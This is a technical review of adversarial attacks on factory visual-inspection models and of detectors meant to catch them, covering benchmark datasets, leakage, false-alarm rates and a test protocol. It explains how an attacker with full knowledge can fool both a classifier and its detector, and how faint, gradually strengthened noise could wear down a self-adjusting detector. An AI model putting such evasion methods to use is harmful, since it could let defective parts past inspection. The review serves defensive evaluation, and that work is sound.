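Khan and Krawczyk studied uncertainty on pictures of products in the first version of *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (October 2025). They tested AnomalyDINO, which works much like PatchCore but needs only 1 to 16 pictures of good parts. It extracts its features with DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network.

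The nearest stored patch can change abruptly as pixels change, which makes it difficult to calculate a useful gradient. Khan and Krawczyk added a linear layer to DINOv2, calculated the gradient through that layer, and used it to alter the pictures with FGSM. They then scored the altered pictures with the original nearest-patch method, without the added layer.

With four reference pictures and a limit of eight levels, the AUROC for finding defects on MVTec AD fell from 0.976 to 0.597. With 16 reference pictures, it fell almost as much, from 0.983 to 0.611. On VisA, it fell from 0.85–0.93 to 0.52–0.63. An attack that followed AnomalyDINO's own score more closely might have done more damage. The later version of the study replaced the linear layer with a small network that predicts each patch's distance, and used 20 steps of PGD.

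The researchers also converted each anomaly score *s* into a probability *p* that the part is defective, using a method called *Platt scaling*:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Fitting the constants *a* and *b* requires examples of both good and defective parts. Khan and Krawczyk then measured uncertainty by entropy, as STRIP does, but with natural logarithms, so the highest possible value is 0.69 instead of 1. With one reference picture, FGSM raised the average entropy from 0.122 to 0.490 on MVTec AD and from 0.414 to 0.659 on VisA. Without Platt scaling, the average on MVTec AD rose only from 0.614 to 0.661.

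Khan and Krawczyk call entropy a practical way to flag attacks, but they only observed that it rose under attack. They don't report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or an AUROC for this use. With a threshold of 0.3 on MVTec AD, the average entropies are consistent with near-perfect detection, but also with catching only 48% of attacked pictures while flagging 41% of clean ones. On VisA, the same threshold would flag at least 29% of clean pictures.

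A stronger attack could also bring the entropy back down. The invented figures below show this for a defective part as the attack pushes its score towards that of a good part.

| Picture of the defective part | Probability of a defect | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Partly successful attack | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Fully successful attack | 0.03 | 0.13 |

FGSM left the scores of good and defective parts largely overlapping, which resembles the middle row. In the later version of the study, PGD reversed the order of the scores on MVTec AD, so many images may fall in the bottom row. An entropy alarm might therefore detect weak attacks but miss the strong ones, which matter most.

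Borderline parts are another likely source of false alarms, because a faint scratch also makes a model unsure. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different error score, which tends to raise false alarms on pictures with many low-confidence predictions. The paper proposes learning how much error is normal at each confidence level and flagging only departures from that. A plant could try this with parts that inspectors find hard to judge.

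### Telling a defect from an attack

An attack on the picture leaves the part unchanged. The most reliable way to tell an attack from a real defect is to examine the part again by a means the attacker doesn't control, such as a separate camera with its own computer, or a person with a magnifying glass. The table lists predictions, not test results, of what a plant could expect in each case.

| What happened | Inspection model's answer | Check for noise across the picture | Independent examination of the part |
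|---|---|---|---|
| Real scratch, no attack | Defective | Normal | Scratch found |
| Good part, noise added to the picture | Defective | Raised if the noise is strong | No defect |
| Scratched part, noise added to the picture | Good | Raised if the noise is strong | Scratch found |
| Scratched part, old picture of a good part replayed | Good | Normal | Scratch found |
| Scratched part with a backdoor trigger on it | Good | Normal | Scratch and trigger found |
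| Dirty lens or failing lamp | Either | May be raised | Depends on the part |

A picture alone is enough to identify an attack only when the attack leaves a trace that defects and camera faults don't. Fine noise across a normally smooth area may be such a trace, but a fault in the camera's sensor could look similar. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) gives an example in which random noise and a deliberate attack each changed a model's label for a face picture from male to female. The study proposes a detector that separates the two, but a plant would need to test it with its own cameras.

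If staff can't tell whether an alarm indicates a defect or an attack, they should hold the part and inspect it directly, because an attacker may have altered the image. Scrapping every flagged part automatically would help an attacker who wants good parts destroyed, and ignoring the alarm could let a defect through. Staff should keep the original image file but leave it out of future training sets until they have confirmed the part's condition.

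A mismatch between the part and the picture's classification could still be an ordinary model error, so staff should next photograph the part again through the normal system and compare the two files. If the part's position, the lighting or a camera fault can't explain the difference, the plant should investigate a possible break-in and recheck parts that recently passed. It should also independently inspect a random sample of passed parts, because three of the attacks in the table make the model accept a scratched part and two of those don't trigger the noise check.

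## Which images of manufactured parts are used for testing, and what do they leave out?

Almost all results on factory images so far come from datasets collected to study defects. These datasets contain scratched, bent and broken parts but no attacks, so each research team has to make its own tampered images. A dataset's contents therefore limit what a study of attacks can measure.

### The main collections

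The table's counts for MVTec AD, MVTec AD 2, VisA and Real-IAD come from *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which compares the sizes of many public collections. A pixel mask marks the pixels that show a defect. The last column lists attack and contamination studies from earlier sections, by method name where there is one.

| Collection | Products | Images | Share defective | Annotation | Studies |
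|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 10 objects and 5 textures, such as bottles, screws and leather | 5,354 | 23% | Pixel masks | Evasion: PatchGuard, COBRA, AdvRAD, OmniAL, Khan and Krawczyk. Contamination: SoftPatch, SoftPatch+, MeDS, Latent Outlier Exposure, Bopeto |
| MVTec AD 2 | 8 products, such as cans, rice and walnuts | 8,004 | 41% | Pixel masks, some of them secret | None found |
| VisA | 12 products, such as circuit boards, capsules and candles | 10,821 | 11% | Pixel masks | Evasion: PatchGuard, COBRA, AdvRAD, Khan and Krawczyk. Contamination: Bopeto |
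| BTAD | 3 industrial products | 2,830 | About 10% | Pixel masks | Evasion: PatchGuard. Accidental contamination: SoftPatch |
| Real-IAD | 30 products in metal, plastic, wood and ceramic | 151,050 | 34% | Pixel masks | Contamination: MeDS |
| NEU-DET | Hot-rolled steel strip | 1,800 | 100% | Boxes and six defect classes | Possibly PoiCGAN, whose steel pictures also have six classes |
| Severstal | Flat steel sheet | 12,568 with public labels | 53% | Pixel masks | None found |
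| Philips logos (private) | Printed logos | 3,564 | 24% | Class labels | Anastasiou and colleagues |
| Philips shaver part (private) | Decorative part | 592 | 66% | Class labels | Anastasiou and colleagues; a related set in the clustering study |
| BAM welding videos | Laser-welded steel seams | 12 training videos | 10 of the 12 videos | Crack or no crack in each frame | Huo and colleagues |

The abstract of *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* describes the paper's images only as an industrial steel dataset, which could be one of the two steel collections or a private dataset.

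Neither the Philips shaver pictures nor the welding videos as prepared by Huo and colleagues appear to be publicly available, so other researchers can't run a stronger attack on the same data or look for mistakes. With the shaver pictures, for example, someone could probably find out in an afternoon why k-means and logistic regression gave such conflicting results. Repeating the experiment on another product wouldn't answer the question, because a different result could come from the product or from an error in the original work.

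### How researchers make an attacked test set

A sound test of an attack detector has five steps:

1. Divide the pictures into four groups: one to train the inspection model, one to train the attack detector, one to set thresholds and one for the final test. Keep all pictures of the same physical part in one group.
2. Train the inspection model on the first group.
3. Attack the pictures in the other three groups, and keep each attacked copy in the same group as its original.
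4. Train the attack detector on the second group, then choose its threshold with the third.
5. Run both systems on the last group. Count the false alarms on good and defective parts separately, and count the attacked pictures that fool the inspection model without setting off an alarm.

The attack detector needs training images that the inspection model was not trained on. A model is often unusually confident about its own training images, so an attack on one of them may look different from an attack on an image of a new part.

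Step 3 requires the true label of every picture, because PGD moves the scores of good and defective parts in opposite directions. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* also uses the pixel masks to push scores down inside the defect and up everywhere else. Outsiders can't aim attacks this way at part of the MVTec AD 2 test data, because MVTec keeps the labels and masks for those pictures secret and scores results on its own server.

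Resizing can also make a test unrealistic. MVTec AD images are 700 to 1,024 pixels wide, and many studies shrink them to about 256 before attacking them. An intruder on the camera's data link would alter the full-size image, and shrinking would then blend up to 16 pixels into one. Random changes would partly cancel out, but an attacker who knew about the resizing could plan for it.

In a poisoning test, the attack must come before the inspection model is trained. The test also needs two test pictures of each defective part, one with the trigger and one without, and a second model trained on clean data to measure how many defects the trigger would hide without poisoning.

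### How leaked pictures inflate a score

*Leakage* occurs when information from the test pictures reaches a model during training. For example, an attack detector might train on clean pictures of two parts and then be tested on those same pictures and attacked copies of them. In the invented example below, the attack adds 2 to a measure of surface roughness that averages 100 across parts.

| Test picture | Roughness | Difference from the same part's training picture | Difference from the average part |
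|---|---|---|---|
| Part A, clean | 94 | 0 | −6 |
| Part A, attacked | 96 | 2 | −4 |
| Part B, clean | 105 | 0 | 5 |
| Part B, attacked | 107 | 2 | 7 |

A detector that has memorised both parts can use the third column, which separates clean from attacked pictures perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1. On a production line every part is new, so the detector can use only the last column. In that column, the clean picture of part B looks more suspicious than the attacked picture of part A, and the AUROC is 0.75. Leakage can occasionally lower a score instead, if the detector has learned to treat everything that looks like part A as untampered.

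Neighbouring video frames cause the same problem without any exact copies. At the speed and frame rate of the welding experiment, the seam moves about 0.02 mm between frames. If a program randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training, about 96% of test frames (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) would have at least one almost identical neighbour in the training set. Assigning each video entirely to training or testing avoids this.

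Cutting large pictures into overlapping squares can also put the same part of a picture in both the training and validation data. In *Detection of Surface Defects in Metallic Materials Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bumbálek, Zoubek and colleagues (2026) cut the Severstal pictures into squares 256 pixels wide at steps of 128 pixels, so each square shares half its area with the next. They state that the original data came already split, but their 23,208 training squares and 5,803 validation squares match an 80/20 split to within one square, which suggests that they split the squares at random after cutting. If so, many validation squares showed steel that the model had already seen. Their study compared defect detectors and involved no attacks, but an attack study that prepared the data this way would have the same weakness.

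Several newer collections include repeated photographs of the same object. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) notes that the same scenes recur under different lighting in MVTec AD 2, and Real-IAD shows each object from five angles. A search for duplicate files won't find these repeats. The Hugging Face version of NEU-DET includes a hash of each image file to help users keep identical images together. An attack that changes a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so researchers also need to record which original each attacked copy came from.

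Ashraf (2026), in *Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line*, a master's thesis at the University of Vaasa, describes making this kind of mistake by accident. Some training pictures of good metal sleeves had ended up in the test set, and the AUROC for finding defects was substantially higher than on a clean test set. The thesis doesn't report the size of the increase, but a calculation shows how large it could be. The clean test set had only ten good sleeves, and the basic model's AUROC was 0.53. If ten memorised sleeves joined them and all scored lower than every defective one, the result would be

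$$\frac{10 \times 0.53 + 10 \times 1}{20} = 0.765$$

The model would be no better at inspecting new sleeves.

### What each collection cannot measure

Every NEU-DET picture shows a defect, so researchers can't use them to measure how often an attack detector would raise a false alarm on good steel, or to test whether an attack would make a defective part pass as good. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, built an inspection system on these pictures and had to define "accept" as a confident finding of a minor defect. The Hugging Face version of NEU-DET sets aside only 30 pictures for validation, so one mistake changes the error rate by more than three percentage points.

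The Severstal dataset includes images of defect-free steel, which makes it better suited to measuring false alarms. Researchers lose this advantage if they remove all of those images, as Bumbálek and colleagues did.

MVTec AD sets aside few of its pictures of good parts for testing. According to *MIAD* (2022), only 467 of its 1,725 test pictures show good parts. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) lists 83 test pictures of bottles, of which 63 are defective. That leaves 20 good bottles, so a single false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. A detector that flagged 14% of good bottles in the long run would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of these 20. Pictures of any one type of defect are also scarce, with an average of about 17 for each of the 73 types, and an attack detector that must learn to ignore real defects would need some of those for training.

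VisA has many more images of defect-free parts, 9,621 according to *Double Helix Diffusion for Cross-Domain Anomaly Image Generation* (2025), so it is better for estimating false alarms under laboratory conditions. Real-IAD is larger still, but its five views of each object aren't five independent tests. BTAD's images come from industrial cameras but cover only three products.

### What happened when good methods met production data

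Baitieva and colleagues tested whether models that excel on MVTec AD also work on production images. They report AUROC and the share of good parts that would pass if the plant set its threshold to miss 2% of defective parts. A model that scored parts at random would pass 2% of the good ones. The table shows their results on BTAD and on VAD, which has 5,000 images of one product. For comparison, the table also includes the AUROC that Nafez and colleagues measured on unattacked MVTec AD images.

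| Inspection model | MVTec AD, AUROC | BTAD, AUROC | BTAD, good parts passed | VAD, AUROC | VAD, good parts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.991 | 0.955 | 67.3% | 0.880 | 16.5% |
| GLASS | 0.999 | 0.909 | 45.5% | 0.792 | 10.3% |
| SimpleNet | 0.996 | 0.897 | 53.5% | 0.697 | 5.3% |
| DRAEM | 0.980 | 0.896 | 55.9% | 0.577 | 1.8% |

To catch 98% of the defective parts in VAD, PatchCore would have to reject more than 83% of the good ones. DRAEM did no better than guessing at that detection rate. GLASS beat PatchCore on MVTec AD but did clearly worse than PatchCore on both sets of production images.

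Production conditions don't explain the whole drop. VAD includes *logical* defects, such as missing or wrongly assembled components, which are hard for these models to detect wherever the images come from. On MVTec LOCO, a laboratory collection that also has logical defects, PatchCore's AUROC was 0.842, lower than on VAD. Baitieva and colleagues warn that real-world collections are not necessarily more valuable than laboratory ones.

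In a more extreme example from Ashraf's thesis, the same SimpleNet program scored between 0.999 and 1.000 on three MVTec AD products but 0.53 on shiny metal sleeves photographed with an inexpensive webcam. The defects covered about 0.08% of each sleeve picture, and some of the supposedly good training parts had marks that looked like defects. Changes to the training raised the score to 0.80, so the method's settings caused part of the problem. Both sleeve scores are rough because the test included only ten good sleeves.

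Training settings can hide a performance gap as well as cause one. Baitieva and colleagues found that many researchers use the test set to decide when to stop training, which leaks test information into the choice of model. On VAD, SimpleNet's AUROC was 0.684 after a fixed 160 passes through the training data, but 0.825 when training stopped based on a separate validation set, after an average of 12 passes. This comparison was fair because the test images played no part in the decision, but it shows how much a researcher could gain by choosing the stopping point with the test set.

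Adding noise, blur, shadows and colour changes to pictures from VAD, BTAD and part of Real-IAD also lowered PatchCore's average AUROC from 0.916 to 0.744, and that of another model, RD4AD, from 0.907 to 0.486. Real changes of lighting, background and camera angle in pictures of aircraft engine blades had a milder effect, lowering AUROC from 0.719 to 0.703 for PatchCore and from 0.727 to 0.556 for GLASS.

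No study appears to have run the same attack detector on both laboratory and production images, so the likely loss of accuracy is unknown. Still, these results suggest that an attack detector that ranks first on MVTec AD may not rank first in a factory. If a defective part already scores close to good ones, an attacker would need to change its image only slightly to make it pass, and small changes are harder to detect. Baitieva and colleagues also observe that most of the models could detect changes in imaging conditions, so an attack detector built like them would probably react to those changes too.

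### What nobody has collected yet

None of the public collections in the table is a continuous record of ordinary production. Plant operators would want weeks of consecutive pictures that include dirty lenses, replaced lamps, new batches of material and changes of product, because these are the events most likely to cause false alarms. *ISP-AD*, which presents a collection of images of screen-printed products with real defects from a factory floor, argues that most public collections favour ideal imaging conditions and make methods look more useful than they are.

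Newer collections have begun to vary the lighting and the camera. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) includes test pictures taken under changed lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one model's score for outlining defects fell by 51.1% when the lighting was mixed. However, the public part of the MVTec AD 2 test set has only 4 to 12 defect-free pictures of each product per lighting condition, and *Reproducing INP-Former* warns that individual differences between conditions are noisy.

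Cao, Cheng and colleagues built M²AD by photographing 999 objects from 12 angles under 10 kinds of lighting, which produced 119,880 pictures. A model called Dinomaly scored 0.996 on MVTec AD but 0.813 on a version of M²AD in which each picture is judged separately. Even that version is easier than a real production line, because the researchers left out about a quarter of the pictures of defective objects, in which the defect was hard to detect, and a factory can't do that. An attack study would have to keep those pictures, or at least count them, because a defect that is invisible under ordinary lighting could be mistaken for a successful attack.

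Pictures of physical attacks on manufactured parts are also missing. A useful collection would show the same good and defective parts before and after someone added a sticker, a smear of grease or an extra lamp, so that researchers could compare real triggers with simulated ones.

A search of the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks also found no shared set of attacked pictures. Khan and Krawczyk, like the other teams, generated their own. This makes it hard to compare detectors, because one team's PGD attack may be far weaker than another's. A fixed set of pictures would only partly solve the problem, since an attack calculated for one model may do little to another, and an adaptive attacker would design new pictures for each detector. The set would also need to include the attacked model, the attack program and its settings, the clean originals, and a record of which part each picture shows. Copyright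 need not prevent sharing, since the licence for MVTec AD 2 lets researchers share altered versions under the same terms for non-commercial use.

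## What would a detector's test score mean on a running production line?

On a line where tampering is rare, most alarms would be false even with a good attack detector. Suppose a plant inspects 100,000 parts a day and an attacker alters the pictures of 20 of them. The attack detector catches 95% of altered pictures and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 19 of the 20 altered pictures, but also about 1,000 of the other 99,980. The share of alarms that are real is

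$$\frac{20 \times 0.95}{20 \times 0.95 + 99{,}980 \times 0.01} \approx \frac{19}{1{,}019} \approx 1.9\%$$

If an inspector needed 30 seconds to check each flagged part, the false alarms would take more than eight hours a day. On days without an attack every alarm would be false, and staff might soon stop taking them seriously. Counting the alarms wouldn't reveal an attack, because even if false alarms occurred independently, their daily number would typically vary by about 30 in either direction, so 19 extra alarms wouldn't stand out.

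For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 19 false alarms a day, a rate of about 0.02%. At that rate, an attack on 20 parts would roughly double the daily number of alarms, and staff could notice the attack from the count alone.

### What a stricter threshold costs

A plant can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more altered pictures. The table shows this for a hypothetical detector whose scores follow two bell curves of the same width, one for untampered pictures and one for altered ones.

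| False-alarm rate | Altered pictures caught, out of 20 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| 0.02% | 13 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.01% | 12 | 10 | 55% |

This detector misses a third of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, despite its near-perfect AUROC of 0.9975. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and the rates below 0.02% make up only one five-thousandth of that range. A detector could have an AUROC of 0.999 and catch nothing at any false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

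Rojas partly avoided this problem by measuring the area only up to a false-alarm rate of 20%, reasoning that a rate such as 50% would be impractical. But on this line, even 20% would mean 20,000 false alarms a day.

Accuracy is also misleading when half of the test pictures are altered, as in the test of *AutoDetect*. On that test, the detector in the opening example would be 97% accurate, and 99% of its alarms would be real. On the production line, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. A program that never raised an alarm would be 50% accurate in the test and 99.98% accurate on the line.

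Photographing each flagged part again could reduce the number of alarms that reach an inspector. If false alarms came only from random noise, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag the same part twice in 0.01% of cases, or about ten times a day. A scratch or a failing lamp would probably set it off both times, so the actual reduction would be smaller. An attacker could avoid the second alarm by not altering the second picture. The plant should therefore have the inspection model judge that picture too, because it would show the defect.

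### How many untampered pictures a claim needs

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent pictures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't reasonably rule out:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies this rule to several test collections, assuming the detector flags none of the pictures. The last column converts the limit into false alarms on a line with 100,000 parts a day.

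| Untampered pictures | Number | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | False alarms a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good shaver parts from Philips | 203 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Good parts in the MVTec AD test set | 467 | 0.64% | 640 |
| All shaver parts from Philips, good and defective | 592 | 0.5% | 500 |
| Street scenes in the two-model test | 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| All printed logos from Philips | 3,564 | 0.08% | 84 |
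| Number needed for a limit of 0.02% | 15,000 | 0.02% | 20 |

A single false alarm raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the plant would need nearly 24,000 pictures to support a claim of 0.02%.

The line in the example produces 15,000 pictures in less than four hours. These would all come from the same lamp and camera position, and perhaps the same batch of material, so they would be weak evidence of the false-alarm rate a month later. A plant should spread the sample over several weeks and include product changes and maintenance.

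### Attackers who know the detector

So far, the attacker has ignored the attack detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined what happens when the attacker doesn't. They tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small everyday pictures (CIFAR-10), and considered three levels of knowledge. Aldahdooh and colleagues use the same levels in their review:

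- With *zero knowledge*, the attacker has a copy of the classifier but doesn't know that there is an attack detector.
- With *limited knowledge*, the attacker knows what type of detector the defender uses but has no copy of it.
- With *perfect knowledge*, the attacker has copies of both the classifier and the detector.

An attacker with perfect knowledge can treat the classifier and the detector as one model. Suppose the classifier gives each of its *N* classes a raw score $Z_i$, and the detector gives a score *D* that is positive for pictures it considers altered. Carlini and Wagner added an extra class, "attacked", with the score

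$$Z_{N+1} = (D + 1)\cdot \max_i Z_i$$

If *D* and the highest class score are both positive, the "attacked" class has the highest score. If *D* is negative, one of the ordinary classes does. The attacker then runs a normal attack on the combined model, aiming for an ordinary class. The invented scores below show how this might work on a picture of a double print.

| Picture | Score for "good" | Score for "double print" | *D* | Score for "attacked" | Combined answer |
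|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 | −0.5 | 3 | Double print |
| Altered to fool only the classifier | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 10.5 | Attacked |
| Altered to fool both | 6 | 4 | −0.3 | 4.2 | Good |

One of the ten detectors was a classifier with an extra class for attacked images. On images of digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks from an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against it, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger than those needed without the detector. They also trained their own copy on separate data, and images altered to fool that copy fooled the original 98% of the time. Keeping a detector's parameters secret may therefore give little protection.

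The most resistant detector ran the classifier about 30 times on each picture, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. If the answers varied too much, it treated the picture as altered. The detector still caught 60% of the pictures altered by the obvious combined attack. Carlini and Wagner then searched for alterations that produced the same wrong answer in many random versions of the network, and these succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the alterations had to be about five times larger than usual but were still too small to see. Testing only the first attack would have made the detector seem fairly secure.

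Another detector worked on MNIST digits because the pixels around the border of those images are almost always black, and attacks tended to brighten them slightly. The detector found no such difference on CIFAR-10. The black-and-white Philips logo pictures may have a similar quirk, and an attacker who knew this could avoid leaving grey pixels.

### Has any detector withstood such attacks since?

No attack detector appears to have withstood strong adaptive attacks across varied kinds of images, though some have withstood them in limited tests. For example, the student–teacher detector that Rojas tested in 2025 held up fairly well on digits and house numbers but not on everyday pictures.

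The two-model check on street scenes by Chen and colleagues did better. They tried to evade it with an adaptive attack, which looked for alterations that made both models wrong while keeping their answers similar. Agreement between the models averaged 0.91 on clean pictures and at most 0.10 when an attack targeted only one model. The adaptive attack raised agreement to 0.52 and still ruined both models' accuracy. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.95.

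An AUROC of 0.95 may not be good enough for a factory. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch half of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and only about 11% at 0.02%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack could be improved, so the AUROC may be lower against a stronger version.

Detectors that look for unusual uncertainty, as in the few-shot study on MVTec AD and VisA, are known to be vulnerable to attacks that lower the model's uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes adaptive attacks that do this while also fooling the model.

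A search found no study that ran an adaptive attack against an attack detector on pictures of manufactured parts. Researchers have run adaptive attacks on hardened inspection models, including AdvRAD, but those models are designed to classify altered pictures correctly, not to flag them. The Philips discriminator would be easy to test because it is a single network with six classes, so an attacker could run PGD with "good print, not attacked" as the target. Its design is close to the extra-class detector that Carlini and Wagner beat every time.

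Factory pictures might make an adaptive attacker's job harder. In both the 2017 and 2025 tests, detectors generally resisted attacks best on handwritten digits, which vary less than everyday pictures. But Carlini and Wagner warn against drawing conclusions from digits alone, and a brushed metal surface could hide an alteration better than a digit's plain background.

### Lamps, vibration and new batches

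Most untampered test pictures come from a short period with stable equipment. Anastasiou and colleagues describe the Philips factory as prone to noise, vibration and errors in capturing and transferring images. An ageing lamp makes pictures darker, and a camera that compensates by amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. Vibration blurs edges, and a new batch of metal may have a rougher surface. Li (2026) notes that earlier methods for monitoring laser welding with cameras became less accurate when the welding settings, the surface or the light changed.

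A small change can cause a large increase in false alarms. Suppose that, in the bell-curve example, an ageing lamp raises every untampered picture's score by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary. The false-alarm rate at the same threshold rises from 0.02% to 0.55%, or from 20 false alarms a day to about 550. Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to such changes. If the threshold had started with a 1% false-alarm rate, the same shift would have multiplied false alarms by only about nine.

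A plant could look for these changes by photographing the same reference part every hour. If the reference part's score rises along with the scores of ordinary parts, the lamp or camera is a likely cause. If only the ordinary parts' scores rise, the cause may be a new batch of material or an attack. This check may not catch a careful attacker, who could leave the reference pictures alone or alter them too.

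If a detector adjusts its own threshold as conditions change, an attacker could add faint noise to many pictures and strengthen it gradually until the detector treats the noise as normal. A person should therefore approve each adjustment after checking new pictures taken with a separate camera.

### Attacks the detector hasn't seen

A detector may also fail when the attack differs from those in its tests. One detector in the 2017 study caught 99% of simple attacks, including FGSM. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version they could train caught only 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. The attacker in this test didn't know about the detector.

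Methods for finding backdoors have similar trouble with unfamiliar triggers. Xu and colleagues tested several of them on traffic sign classifiers with a backdoor triggered by a laser spot:

- Activation clustering missed 90% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 29% of the clean ones. Flagging 29% of all pictures at random would have found nearly three times as many poisoned ones.
- STRIP missed 63% of the pictures that contained the trigger. Xu and colleagues suggest that the laser spots varied so much that blending still produced varied answers.
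- Neural Cleanse looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, but 95% of the unaffected classes needed a smaller pattern than the attacker's class did. A laser spot is larger than the stickers in earlier tests.

These results suggest that the methods could also fail on the welding attack, whose trigger is also a spot of light. They don't show that the methods would fail there, because the welding camera and the simulated spot vary much less than street signs and laser pointers.

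### The time available for each part

A line that inspects 100,000 parts in 24 hours has 0.86 seconds for each. In that time it must photograph the part, run the inspection model and the attack detector, and send the result to the gate that removes rejected parts. *Evaluating Vision Transformer Models for Visual Quality Control in Industrial Manufacturing* (2024) describes inspection as a choice between accuracy and speed, and reviews combinations of image networks and anomaly detectors to find ones small and fast enough for factories. An attack detector would take computing time from the inspection model on the same computer.

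The two-model check processes 20 pictures a second, so it would take about 0.05 seconds per picture. The detector that runs the classifier 30 times would take 0.3 seconds if each run took 0.01 seconds. Either could be fast enough for this line. The welding camera records 778 frames a second, which leaves only 1.3 milliseconds for each. At its reported speed, the two-model check could examine about one in 39 of those frames.

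Several computers working in parallel could handle more pictures, but they must still check each picture before the part reaches the gate. A plant could instead save the pictures and check them before shipping the parts. At 20 pictures a second, checking a day's production would take less than an hour and a half. This could catch an attack before any defective parts left the factory, as long as the attacker couldn't alter the saved pictures.

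### A test protocol

The following protocol combines Carlini and Wagner's advice with the needs of a production line.

1. **Define the attacker.** State which pictures the attacker can alter, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the inspection model and the attack detector.
2. **Test on new products or days.** Train the detector and set its threshold on one group, then keep both fixed for the final test. A plant that makes only one product can use later weeks. This also prevents the leakage that random splits can cause.
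3. **Include unfamiliar attacks.** Leave at least one type of attack out of training. Use strong attacks that take many steps as well as FGSM, and include replayed pictures if the attacker could send them.
4. **Run an adaptive attack.** Give the attacker a copy of the detector and try several ways of fooling both models. If the first attempt fails, find out why before calling the detector secure.
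5. **Fix a low false-alarm rate.** Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A plant should also choose a rate that its staff can handle, such as 0.02%, and test enough untampered pictures to support it.
6. **Count the defects that get through.** Report the share of altered pictures of defective parts that fool the inspection model without setting off an alarm. Count real defects that it misses without an attack separately.

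The 3/*n* rule also applies to the last step. If none of 300 altered pictures gets a defective part accepted, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

The table scores the main studies of attack detectors on pictures of manufactured parts. "None found" means a search found no such test.

| Study | Attacker's knowledge of the detector | New products or days | Unfamiliar attacks | Adaptive attack | Detection at a fixed low false-alarm rate | Defects missed by the whole system |
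|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastasiou and colleagues (Philips discriminator) | Not stated | No | No, one attack per experiment | No | No, accuracy only | No |
| Rožanec and colleagues (shaver clustering) | Not stated | No | No, only PGD | No | No | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues (circuit board filter) | None found | None found | FGSM only, not used to train the filter | None found | No | None found |
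| Khan and Krawczyk (uncertainty) | None found | None found | FGSM only, not used to train the detector | None found | No | None found |
| Jiang and colleagues (transparency check) | None found | Partly, but no detection rates for the other products | None found | None found | Partly, 95.4% caught at a rate of 3.2% | None found |

Even the transparency check, which has the clearest published error rates, would raise about 3,200 false alarms a day on the example line if it performed as it did in testing.

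Rojas's adaptive test came closer to this protocol but used images from outside manufacturing. Its false-alarm rate of 10% would mean 10,000 false alarms a day on this line.

The welding and steel studies aren't in the table because they examined attacks rather than attack detectors. Huo and colleagues did measure missed cracks, which is the kind of result step 6 requires. For a model that grades defects, as in *Poisoning object detection models for surface defect inspection*, the final count should also include serious defects that the model reports as harmless.

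A plant could begin measuring false alarms without staging any attacks. It could run the detector alongside normal production for several weeks and record its alarms without acting on them automatically. Staff would need to investigate each alarm before counting it as false, because it could be a real attack.
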